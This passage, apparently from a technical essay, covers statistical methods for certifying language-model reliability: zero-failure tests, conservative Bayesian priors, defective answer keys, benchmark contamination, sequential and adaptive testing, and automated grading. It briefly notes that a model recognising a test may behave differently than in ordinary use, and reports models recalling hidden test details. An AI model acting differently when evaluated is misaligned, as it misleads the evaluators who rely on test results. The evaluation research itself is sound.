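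Faster testing helps only in some cases. If a system receives one input a day and the examiner can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 1.3 years instead of a million years. Language models look promising here, since they can answer questions much faster than any one user asks them. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that somebody also has to check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's annotation costs come from the same difficulty.

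The limits that Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose are far looser than those for aircraft, so the necessary test is large but feasible. It becomes less feasible as the number of users grows. A service that answers a million questions a day would give about 500 ridiculous answers daily at a rate of one in 1,950. To promise a 95% chance of a day with no ridiculous answers, the examiner would need a test of 58 million answers, none of them ridiculous.

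Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They asked what an observer should believe after watching a program run without failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about its reliability, the probability that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

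After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. An observer who wants even odds on a billion hours has to watch a billion failure-free hours first, unless he already had strong grounds for trusting the program.

Applied to questions, this formula gives a 95% chance (1,900/2,000) that the next 100 answers will be clean after 1,900 clean answers, about a third of the 5,841 that the zero-failure test requires. The difference comes from the starting assumption, because Littlewood and Strigini's observer averages over all the failure rates he considered possible, while the zero-failure test has to protect against every rate above the limit. A system that gives a ridiculous answer once in 635 questions will produce 1,900 clean answers 5% of the time, but its chance of answering the next 100 cleanly is only 85%.

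In one system they examined, as developers repaired faults, the mean time to failure rose by only a factor of 3.7 while total testing time rose by a factor of 12, because the most frequent faults had already been fixed. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the program depends on how long it has run without failure since the repair. Likewise, an examiner who finds a ridiculous answer and has the developer retrain the model can't count the old version's clean answers toward the new version's total.

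IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing of software but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

### Adding earlier evidence to the test

Before engineers test a system, they usually know how its developers built it and how similar systems performed, and they would like this evidence to shorten the test. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that it could, but doubted that it would help much. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. The old record also may not apply to the new product, because it's hard to say how similar two pieces of software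 are.

Another difficulty is that an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. An engineer may be able to defend one or two statements about the rate, but hardly a whole distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference was a response to this problem. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) credits the method to Bishop and colleagues and gives examples of the statements it can use, such as "I am 90% confident" that the failure probability is below 0.001. Of all the priors that agree with these statements, the analyst uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains.

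The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that, before the test, the examiner has confidence θ that the rate of ridiculous answers is at most ε, where ε is below RID. The worst prior places all of θ exactly at ε, which makes a good system as likely as possible to slip up during the test. It places the rest just above RID, where a bad system is most likely to get through. After n clean answers, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

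θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − RID)ⁿ].

Suppose RID is 0.00051 and ε is a tenth of that. An examiner who starts out 90% confident that the rate of ridiculous answers is at most ε needs about 1,620 clean answers to become 95% confident that it is at most RID. If he starts at 80%, he needs about 3,380. If he starts at 50%, he needs about 6,380, which is more than the zero-failure test requires.

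These figures give the probability that this system meets the limit, which the zero-failure test does not provide. They are only as reliable as θ. An examiner who is 90% confident that the rate is ten times better than required has already assumed most of what the test was meant to show. He needs evidence for that assumption from outside the test. For a new language model, the evidence might be a record of earlier versions, but retraining may have changed the model in ways that nobody understands.

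*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to test runs that may influence one another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) warns that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations and on the claim. An examiner therefore can't assume that the worst prior for one claim, such as that the rate is below RID, is also the worst for another, such as that the next 100 answers will be clean.

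### Wrong answer keys and mistaken graders

All these calculations assume that the examiner recognizes every ridiculous answer and never condemns a good one. Mistakes in the answer key can easily be more common than ridiculous answers. If one correct answer in 1,000 is scored 0 by mistake, a perfect system has only a 0.3% chance of getting through 5,841 questions without a 0. To have a 95% chance, it needs such mistakes to affect at most about one answer in 114,000. With right-or-wrong scoring, every error in the key is a mistake of this kind.

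Real answer keys are much worse than that. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined samples from fifteen popular tests that many researchers regarded as solved. They gave each question to several language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In the fourteen tests without images, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise defective, and corrected the answers to 26 others. One removed question had ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in the next.

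These defects accounted for many of the apparent failures. After the cleaning, average errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K, a harder set of school problems. The remaining errors were genuine, so a developer who blamed the last few percent of failures on GSM8K entirely on the answer key would have been wrong in about half the cases.

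As systems improve, mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of their remaining errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models on several image-recognition tests were on images flagged as mislabelled. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), experts corrected the labels of 211 items in a test of word meanings. The corrections changed 190 of the answers given by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from wrong to right, and five from right to wrong.

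In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined answers that had been marked wrong on six tests. On the three tests built from published exercises, they found the model at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. Some automatic graders failed to recognize equivalent algebraic expressions. One gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

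Most of the faults in CritPt, a set of research-level problems, were in the grading. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a published score of 32% on 70 of the problems. On the 56 problems that Ansari and colleagues audited, it scored 83% when they graded it themselves against their own solutions, before they repaired any questions.

Removing false alarms takes fairly little work, because the examiner needs to recheck only the answers with a score of 0. If the grader marks 1% of correct answers as ridiculous, that is about 58 answers in a test of 5,841. But the grader may also accept a ridiculous answer, and rechecking the failures won't reveal this. If the grader catches only half of the ridiculous answers, 5,841 clean marks show that the true rate is below twice the limit, so the examiner needs twice as many questions to show that it is below the limit itself.

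He would also have to find out how many ridiculous answers the grader misses. Having people mark a random subset of the answers works for the average score but is of little use here, because a system at the limit gives, on average, only one ridiculous answer in two thousand. He could instead plant ridiculous answers among the real ones and count how many the grader catches, though planted ones may be easier to spot than the system's own.

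Both audits were better at finding false failures than false passes. Vendrow and colleagues could not detect a defective question if every model gave the answer in the key. On four of the six physics tests, Ansari and colleagues checked only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so its wrong answers that had been marked right still counted in the corrected score.

### What measurements of AI systems show

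Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models met their standard only in very narrow domains, such as the capitals of countries, and failed in larger or more demanding ones. Instead of running their test, they offered a November 2023 conversation with ChatGPT as an example and judged from experience that it was typical. In the conversation, event B happens during event A, and event C starts after A starts and ends before B ends. This doesn't settle whether B or C started first, but ChatGPT put B before C and then, when challenged, C before B. Because the conversation was chosen by hand, it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

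Vendrow and colleagues provide better evidence, for models available in January 2025. The best performer, OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort setting, made 13 errors on the 2,752 cleaned questions without images, or about one in 210. That is about nine times the limit of one in 1,950, if every wrong answer counts as ridiculous. Some of these mistakes would strike most people as absurd. Most models failed a question in which someone stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the model had to say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

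On the four easiest sets of arithmetic problems, o1 made no errors in 694 questions. By the rule of three, its error rate on those sets could still be as high as about 0.43%, which is eight times the limit. Even a perfect score on all 2,752 questions would not have been enough to certify o1.

Some mistakes followed a pattern. One version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems where the answer was a prime number, it made this error 20% of the time. Such a flaw has little effect on average accuracy across all of arithmetic, but a user who asks this kind of question will see the error often.

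The models of 2026 are much stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between 79% and 95% on the corrected physics tests, which would be enough for a passing grade of 0.7 if the tests had enough questions and sampled the domain fairly. The scores don't show how many of the wrong answers were ridiculous, because a slip in the last line of a long derivation counts the same as an absurd reply. The questions are also too hard to show how often the model still makes simple mistakes.

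Such scores also don't separate confident falsehoods from admissions of ignorance. A model that answered "I don't know" to every problem it could not solve would get the same accuracy as one that invented an answer each time, although Leyton-Brown and Shoham's scoring rule could treat the two very differently. Tests of abstention also have problems with their answer keys. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, checks whether a model will decline to answer questions that the accompanying text does not answer. Vendrow and colleagues found that many of these questions were ambiguous or made no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

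A full test would require thousands of random questions from a stated domain, a scoring rule that distinguishes ridiculous answers from ordinary mistakes, and a grader whose errors are rarer than the failures it has to find. None of these studies meets all three requirements.

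## Do the sampled questions stand for the questions that will be asked?

A certificate covers a system's answers to questions drawn from one distribution, but users may ask questions from another. Suppose that 0.1% of a system's answers are ridiculous, the most the certificate allows, and that all of them concern a topic that makes up 1% of the test. On that topic, the system gives a ridiculous answer to one question in ten. Someone who asks only about that topic has an 88% chance of getting at least one ridiculous answer in his first 20 questions, even though the certificate is correct.

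Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift. If no question is more than k times as common among a user's questions as in the test, his rate of ridiculous answers is at most k times the tested rate. In the example, k is 100. The examiner would need about 584,000 clean answers on the general test, instead of 5,841, to promise this user a rate of one in 1,950. A separate test of the topic would need only another 5,841 clean answers, but the examiner would have to know which topic to test. Separate tests of 20 topics would take about 117,000 questions.

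### Who chooses the questions and their weights

Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that a large domain with fuzzy boundaries is hard to specify, but take the domain as given. Theorem 1 holds for any question distribution, so the proof can't show that the examiner chose a suitable one. A developer who writes his own test can leave out the questions his system answers badly. The certificate should therefore describe its domain precisely enough for a buyer to compare it with the questions he expects to ask.

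Few AI benchmarks use randomly sampled questions. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used random sampling at least in part, including 7.0% that used nothing else. Another 12.3% relied entirely on material that was easy to obtain, and 27.0% did so in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review was mainly about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure, and only 53.4% of the articles included evidence for it.

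One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will do with larger numbers.

The review shows how researchers built and defended their benchmarks, but not how well the scores predict performance in use. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and most articles had only one main reviewer.

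SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks mentioned earlier, accepts a fix if it passes automated tests. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, checked fixes more directly by asking four maintainers of three of the benchmark's software projects to review 296 written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They also approved only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. After METR adjusted for this, the acceptance rate for AI-written fixes was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. This gap comes from the scoring rule rather than the choice of questions, but either can make a certificate misleading.

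A new choice of tasks can also change how systems rank. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding benchmark from a company that sells a coding agent, draws on more projects and more kinds of work than its predecessor, "to better reflect the real distribution of coding work". Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third to last among the six models compared. Cognition also made the tasks larger and the grading stricter, so the scores don't show how much of the change came from the new mix of work.

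### Different wordings and new versions

Users rarely word a question as the test writer did. To include natural rephrasings, the examiner can draw a question and then ask it in just one wording, chosen at random. Answers to several wordings of the same question would not be independent.

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built a benchmark called GSM-Symbolic to test whether small changes to a question affect models' accuracy. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics set, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In harder versions, a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

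Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated Mirzadeh and colleagues' main experiment with 20 of the models. They treated the 50 versions of each problem as related, and found a statistically significant change in performance for only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change for four of the eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to ask the same questions in new forms, but had partly moved to a domain with harder arithmetic.

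This doesn't prove that the other twelve models were unaffected, because 100 templates may be too few to reveal a small drop. The models were also small and old by 2026 standards. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports the effects of seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems, each at several strengths. The stronger models largely handled new wording and formatting but did badly on questions with impossible premises.

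A user's request may also leave out information that the test supplies. Every task in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, includes a list of requirements, which an ordinary request may lack. *RealSWE* (2026) therefore rewrites benchmark tasks as realistic user requests.

### Questions too obvious to ask

Test writers may leave out questions whose answers everyone knows. Leyton-Brown and Shoham raise this possibility but doubt it is serious, because a system without such background knowledge would eventually fail on harder questions. They still advise examiners to watch for it.

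Their reply works only if the harder questions use the missing knowledge often enough for the examiner to notice the failures. A perfect score on AIME would reveal little about arithmetic with large numbers. Or suppose each hard problem takes 20 elementary steps and the system gets one step in 2,000 absurdly wrong. It will fail about 1% of the problems for this reason, which the examiner is unlikely to notice if it fails 10% for other reasons. He will probably also mistake these failures for ordinary errors in a long derivation, whereas a user who asks about the single step will see an absurd answer. The version of Claude that rounded 737 buses up to 738 had a flaw of this kind.

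A mechanical question generator includes the obvious questions but may give them almost no chance of being sampled, as happened with single-digit products in the earlier multiplication example.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham would let examiners add questions as gaps appear, and would hold developers responsible for questions they had not foreseen. But questions added because the system failed on them are not a random sample, so the examiner has to redefine the domain and draw a new random sample from it.

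### Questions seen in training

If the training data include the test questions, a problem known as contamination, a good score may show only that the system remembers the answers. Drawing test questions at random from a published list doesn't help, because the whole list may be in the training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's label.

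Memory is especially useful when a test is defective. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious defects in 59.4% of them, including tests that required details the problem never mentioned. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled the unstated detail from the software's release notes. The audit doesn't estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

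In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, for contamination. They gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after its answer. Then they counted the other questions from the same benchmark that the model wrote out in full, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error. Two of the other models reproduced 6.7% and 9.1%. When Qin and colleagues marked every reproduced question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last.

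This penalty probably exaggerates the effect of leakage, because a model might have solved a leaked question anyway. ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, and the penalty cut its score by 74 points. But the published figures imply that it answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly, only six points more than the roughly 86% it got right among the others. It may also have memorized some of those others without reproducing them, so its accuracy on new questions could be lower than 86%.

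Qin and colleagues also ran two coding agents on 89 tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE and on altered versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may simply be harder, as some of the GSM-Symbolic problems were. Another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.0, provides more specific evidence. An automatic judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules from the hidden tests that were not in its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on only one.

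Contamination can vary by subject. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of it in 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the researchers replaced direct wording with indirect references in 100 questions, the average accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 points overall and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. But indirect references are also harder to follow, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

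Some rankings change little when possibly contaminated tasks are removed. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of algorithm design, checked for contamination by giving models only the titles of the published papers behind its tasks and asking what the papers contained. When the tasks whose papers seemed familiar were left out, some models in the middle of the ranking changed places, but the leaders did not.

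The best protection against leaked questions is to write new ones for each test. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three leading models guessed hidden answer options much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. New random draws from the arithmetic domain should be even safer, because training data probably contain at most a small part of its 4 × 10¹² questions. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) recommends an audit trail for published coding benchmarks that includes checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

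A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently during it than in ordinary use, and random sampling does not protect against this.

### Users who look for failures

The ridiculousness limit does not apply to someone who hunts for failures, because he does not draw questions at random. At a limit of one in 1,950, a system could give ridiculous answers to about two billion questions in the arithmetic domain and still deserve its certificate. A user who tried random questions with a script would find one of them after about 2,000 attempts on average, if he could recognize it. If the system always answers that question the same way, he and anyone he tells can then get a ridiculous answer every time they ask it.

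If one bad answer could do serious harm, the examiner needs to search deliberately for failures as well as sample at random, because the search may find faults that a random sample would miss. But if the search finds none, he can't calculate a confidence bound from that result, because he doesn't know how likely the search was to find a fault that exists.

### When the system changes

A certificate covers only the system that took the test, so the examiner has to test each retrained version. At $10 per judgment, a developer who released a new version every month would spend about $700,000 a year on zero-failure tests to keep one domain certified.

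Scores can also vary widely for the same model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes measurements by Epoch AI, a research organization. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that controls the model and gives it tools moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on a set of science questions when Epoch reached it through some hosting companies, and below 40% through others. Causes of such differences included shortened responses and wrongly transmitted settings. With a passing grade of 0.7, the same model could pass at one host and fail at another, so a certificate has to name the host, settings and surrounding software along with the model version.

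### Sampling from real use

An examiner can match a test to what users ask by drawing its questions at random from a record of their past questions. Obvious questions and odd wordings then appear about as often as users produce them, so the examiner doesn't have to guess how common each kind is.

A new system has no record of users' questions, and an old record describes past users. People may also stop asking for things that a system does badly, which leaves its record with easier questions than new users would ask. Small groups of users and rare topics remain a problem, because a topic with 1% of the traffic gets only about 1% of the sample. If mistakes on a rare topic are especially harmful, the examiner still has to decide how much extra weight to give it.

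Real questions also come without an answer key, so experts have to judge the replies. If the developer trains on the same record, the test questions will be contaminated, so the examiner should use only questions that users asked after the training data ended.

Private work is harder to obtain in quantity. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed programming tasks from other companies' private code, with solutions that are not on the public internet. It scored 640 runs by eight combinations of model and software, but on only ten tasks. The best combination solved 38.8%. If each task counts as one question, the Chernoff bounds at δ = 0.05 put that combination's average over similar work between about 10% and 75%, even under the generous assumption that the ten tasks were a random sample.

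## Can the number of questions be cut without explanations?

Expert judgments are expensive, so an examiner will want to reach the same verdict with fewer of them. Several statistical methods reduce the number of questions by using information that a fixed random sample ignores, but most require an extra assumption.

### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

An examiner who checks the results along the way can stop early when a system is clearly good or clearly bad. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this, because it applies only to a sample size chosen in advance. Procedure 4.1 seems to allow something similar, since Leyton-Brown and Shoham call for a larger sample whenever the first is inconclusive, but extending the sample raises the risk of a wrong pass, as it did with the zero-failure test.

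Suppose the examiner uses the exact binomial test with δ at 0.05. A system just below the passing grade passes the first sample about 5% of the time. If he doubles the sample when the system fails the first one, its total chance of passing rises to about 8%. With five evenly spaced checks, it is about 13%. With right-or-wrong scores, the Chernoff bound is conservative enough that a few extensions do little harm in practice, but the theorem no longer guarantees the result. If he checks after every question and sets no limit on the sample size, a system very slightly below the passing grade has roughly an even chance of passing. Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe a version of their procedure that updates the bounds as answers arrive, and say that its theorem applies at every point. It applies at any point chosen in advance, but not at one the examiner chooses because the result looks good.

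The simplest correction is to divide δ among a fixed number of planned checks. Two checks at 0.025 each keep the total within 0.05, but each needs about 23% more questions than a single check at 0.05.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a better method in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the examiner wants to distinguish a system that averages 0.75 from one that averages 0.7, and scores each answer as right or wrong. He starts with 1, multiplies it by 0.75/0.7 after each right answer, and by 0.25/0.3 after each wrong one. The product is the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable these answers are from the better system than from the worse one. He passes the system if the ratio reaches 20 and fails it if the ratio falls to 0.1.

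If the true average is 0.7, the mean of the multiplier is

0.7 × (0.75/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.25/0.3) = 1,

and for a weaker system it is below 1. The mean of the product therefore never rises above 1, whenever the examiner stops. By Markov's inequality, the ratio reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, so δ is 0.05 however often he looks. The same argument in reverse shows that a system with an average of 0.75 fails at most 10% of the time. Both guarantees extend to partial credit if he multiplies by 1 + (s − 0.7)/4.2 after an answer with score s.

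A test of fixed length with the same two error rates needs nearly 700 questions. Wald's test needs about 400 on average if the system's true average is 0.75 and about 320 if it is 0.7. It needs the most, about 550 on average, when the true average is about halfway between those two values, though a single test can run well past 700.

Wald's test needs no assumption about the system, but the examiner must choose the two averages in advance, and a poor choice wastes questions. A system with a true average of 0.9 needs about 70 questions to pass the test above, but only about 26 to pass one that distinguishes 0.9 from 0.7. A confidence sequence avoids this choice. For every possible average y, the examiner runs a similar test against a mixture of all the higher averages, and after each question he rules out the values of y whose ratio has reached 1/δ. The smallest remaining value is his lower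 bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, no bound in the sequence is above the true average, so he can stop at any time. If the system has answered 90 out of 100 questions correctly, an evenly weighted mixture gives a lower bound of about 0.79, compared with 0.81 from the Chernoff bound for a fixed sample.

When the test is for ridiculous answers, sequential testing mainly helps good systems that occasionally give one. Suppose the test compares the limit of one in 1,950 with a rate a tenth as high. A system that gives no ridiculous answers passes after about 6,490 questions, slightly more than the 5,841 in the zero-failure test. Each ridiculous answer adds about 4,990 questions instead of ending the test. If the examiner keeps asking questions, a system at a tenth of the limit eventually passes, after about 8,700 questions on average. The fixed test needed 15,100 questions to give that system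 a 99% chance of passing.

### Dividing the domain into parts

In stratified sampling, the examiner divides the domain into parts, or strata, and samples each one separately. He has to know each stratum's share of the question distribution. Write wₕ for the share of stratum h, μₕ for the system's average score there, σₕ² for the variance of its scores, and nₕ for the number of questions. The estimate of the overall average is the sum of the stratum averages, each multiplied by its share. Since the samples are independent, its variance is

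Σ wₕ² σₕ² / nₕ.

A simple random sample of n questions has variance σ²/n, where μ is the overall average and

σ² = Σ wₕ σₕ² + Σ wₕ (μₕ − μ)².

The second sum arises because a random sample may contain too many questions from an easy stratum. If the examiner gives each stratum its exact share of the questions, so that nₕ = wₕn, the second sum disappears and the variance is Σ wₕσₕ²/n. He can reduce the variance further by asking more questions in the strata where scores vary most. The variance is smallest when nₕ is proportional to wₕσₕ, and it is then (Σ wₕσₕ)²/n.

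Suppose a system answers every question in one stratum correctly and 33% in a second stratum of equal size. Its overall average is 0.665 and the variance of a single score is 0.2228, of which 0.1106 comes from differences within the strata and the rest from the difference between them. Equal allocation therefore needs about 496 questions to match the precision of 1,000 random ones. Because the first stratum has no variance, the best allocation draws every question from the second and needs 248.

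The last figure assumes the examiner already knows that the system is perfect on half the domain. Explanations are meant to supply such knowledge, and without them he has to test both halves. If he asks 250 questions in each half, computes a Chernoff bound for each with δ/2, and combines the two, his lower bound on the overall average is about 0.619. A simple random sample of 500 questions with the same overall average gives 0.612, and it would take about 660 questions to reach 0.619. Testing the halves separately therefore saves about a quarter of the questions rather than half. Moving 150 questions from the strong half to the weak one lowers the combined bound to 0.616, because only 100 answers then support the perfect score.

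Stratification does not reduce the number of questions needed when none of the answers is ridiculous. If each stratum gets questions in proportion to its size, the upper bound on the overall rate of ridiculous answers is still about 3/n. Any other allocation makes the bound worse, because the ridiculous answers could all be in the stratum that the examiner tested least relative to its size.

### Choosing questions to suit the system

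An adaptive test gives harder questions to a system that is doing well and easier ones to a system that is struggling. It relies on item response theory, which educational testers use to describe how a candidate's ability and a question's properties determine the chance of a right answer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use the three-parameter version:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

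Here, θ is the system's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. The discrimination a controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and c is the chance that a very weak system gets the question right. Setting c to 0 gives the two-parameter model, and also making a the same for every question gives the Rasch model.

In the two-parameter model, the information a question provides about ability is a²P(1 − P). *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows for one benchmark that the information is highest when the question's difficulty is close to the system's ability.

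Li and colleagues estimated the three parameters from the answers of more than 3,000 language models to five benchmarks. A new model starts with an estimated ability of 0, the middle of the scale. After each answer, the program updates the estimate and picks the next question at random from the five most informative. The test has at least 30 questions and ends when the standard error is small enough or after 500 questions.

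On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, 41 adaptively chosen questions out of 5,600 were enough to estimate a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. But the precision of a random sample also hardly depends on the size of the benchmark, and 100 random questions had an average error of 2.4 points. On WinoGrande, 70 adaptive questions did about as well as 100 random ones, with errors of 4.8 and 4.9 points. On TruthfulQA, 48 adaptive questions did slightly worse than 100 random ones. Adaptive selection thus needs roughly 30% to 60% fewer questions than random sampling, but estimating its parameters requires running thousands of models.

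Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, ranking ten new models with six adaptive questions out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark. Six random questions gave only 0.73, but 38 gave 0.93. On HarmBench, random questions did as well as adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, about 556 random questions gave a correlation of 0.9, while 3,000 adaptive questions gave only 0.82. These results are also about rankings, and ten models can be ranked correctly even if all of them are below the passing grade.

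An adaptive test gives a valid verdict only if the item model fits the system. The Rasch and two-parameter models both assume that a more able system is more likely to succeed on every question, as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out. The version of Claude that rounded 737 buses up to 738 had a weakness that its general ability would not have predicted. Xiao and colleagues also object that these methods often assume abilities follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for a small set of models.

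Certificates are needed for new systems, which may not resemble the models used to estimate the parameters. Li and colleagues tested this on ARC, a set of science questions. When they estimated the parameters without any models from the Mixtral family and then tested 321 Mixtral models, the average error in accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. The error was also 4.4 points when they estimated the parameters from models released before May 2024 and tested later ones. These errors are moderate, but they come from open models that are old by 2026 standards.

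Adaptive tests are a poor way to look for ridiculous answers. The ridiculousness limit is meant to control absurd mistakes on easy questions, and adaptive tests avoid easy questions because they provide little information about the system's ability. A question that the system answers correctly 99.9% of the time provides about 1/250 as much information as an equally discriminating one that it answers correctly half the time. Before testing, Li and colleagues discarded every question that more than 95% of the models answered correctly.

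### Letting an automatic grader mark most answers

Human marks on a random subset of answers, which can correct an AI grader's bias, also let the examiner leave most of the marking to the grader. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of grades. If N answers have automatic grades and n of those also have human grades, the estimate of the average is

(human average on the n) + λ × (automatic average on all N − automatic average on the n).

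When λ is 1, the estimate is the automatic average corrected by the average difference between human and automatic grades. When λ is 0, the estimate ignores the automatic grader. The method chooses λ from the data, so a poor grader gets little weight. A grader that always grades 0.1 too high doesn't affect the estimate, because the error appears in both automatic averages and cancels.

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between human and automatic grades. Arawjo gives the number of human grades that would be equally informative on their own as

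n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

With 100 human grades, 1,000 automatic ones and ρ² of 0.4, the estimate is as precise as one from 156 human grades alone. If ρ² is 0.6 and an automatic grader marks 10,000 answers, 426 human grades give the same precision as 1,000 would alone. At $10 each, the human marking then costs about $4,300 instead of $10,000.

For small samples, Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human grades for each system or condition and never relying on fewer than 15. He recommends the method when ρ² is at least 0.4, where his simulations showed a gain of about 1.5 times. Below 0.2, the grader is not worth using. An examiner who tunes the grader on the human-marked answers will underestimate its errors.

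The correction can be needed even when the grader agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulated examples, their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the grader tended to give longer answers higher scores. A change to a system's instructions improved its answers by 1.5 points out of 25 but made them shorter, and the grader's uncorrected scores showed a difference of −0.08. With 15 human grades per version, the corrected estimate was 1.43, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

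The usual intervals for these estimates rely on the normal approximation, so they lack the strict guarantee of the Chernoff bound. The estimates are also of little use for the ridiculousness limit. Suppose a grader catches 90% of ridiculous answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one answer in 1,950 is ridiculous, nearly all the grader's flags are false alarms, ρ² is only about 0.04, and the automatic grades add almost nothing. The few hundred answers that people mark will probably include no ridiculous ones, so a grader with no false alarms will agree with people on every answer, and the method will treat it as perfect. Arawjo notes that his software does not yet guard against this. He suggests adding two invented answers to the human-marked set, one that the grader wrongly flags and one that it wrongly passes.

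### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so each question has its own probability of a bad answer. The zero-failure test counts every good answer the same, whether the probability of a bad one was one in 100 or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

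They convert each question's probability p of an undesired answer to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the share of questions with a score above ψ follows a simple law when ψ is large:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in a sample of 100 to 1,000 questions, then extend it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new questions from the same distribution. They also generated those new questions, so they could check the forecasts.

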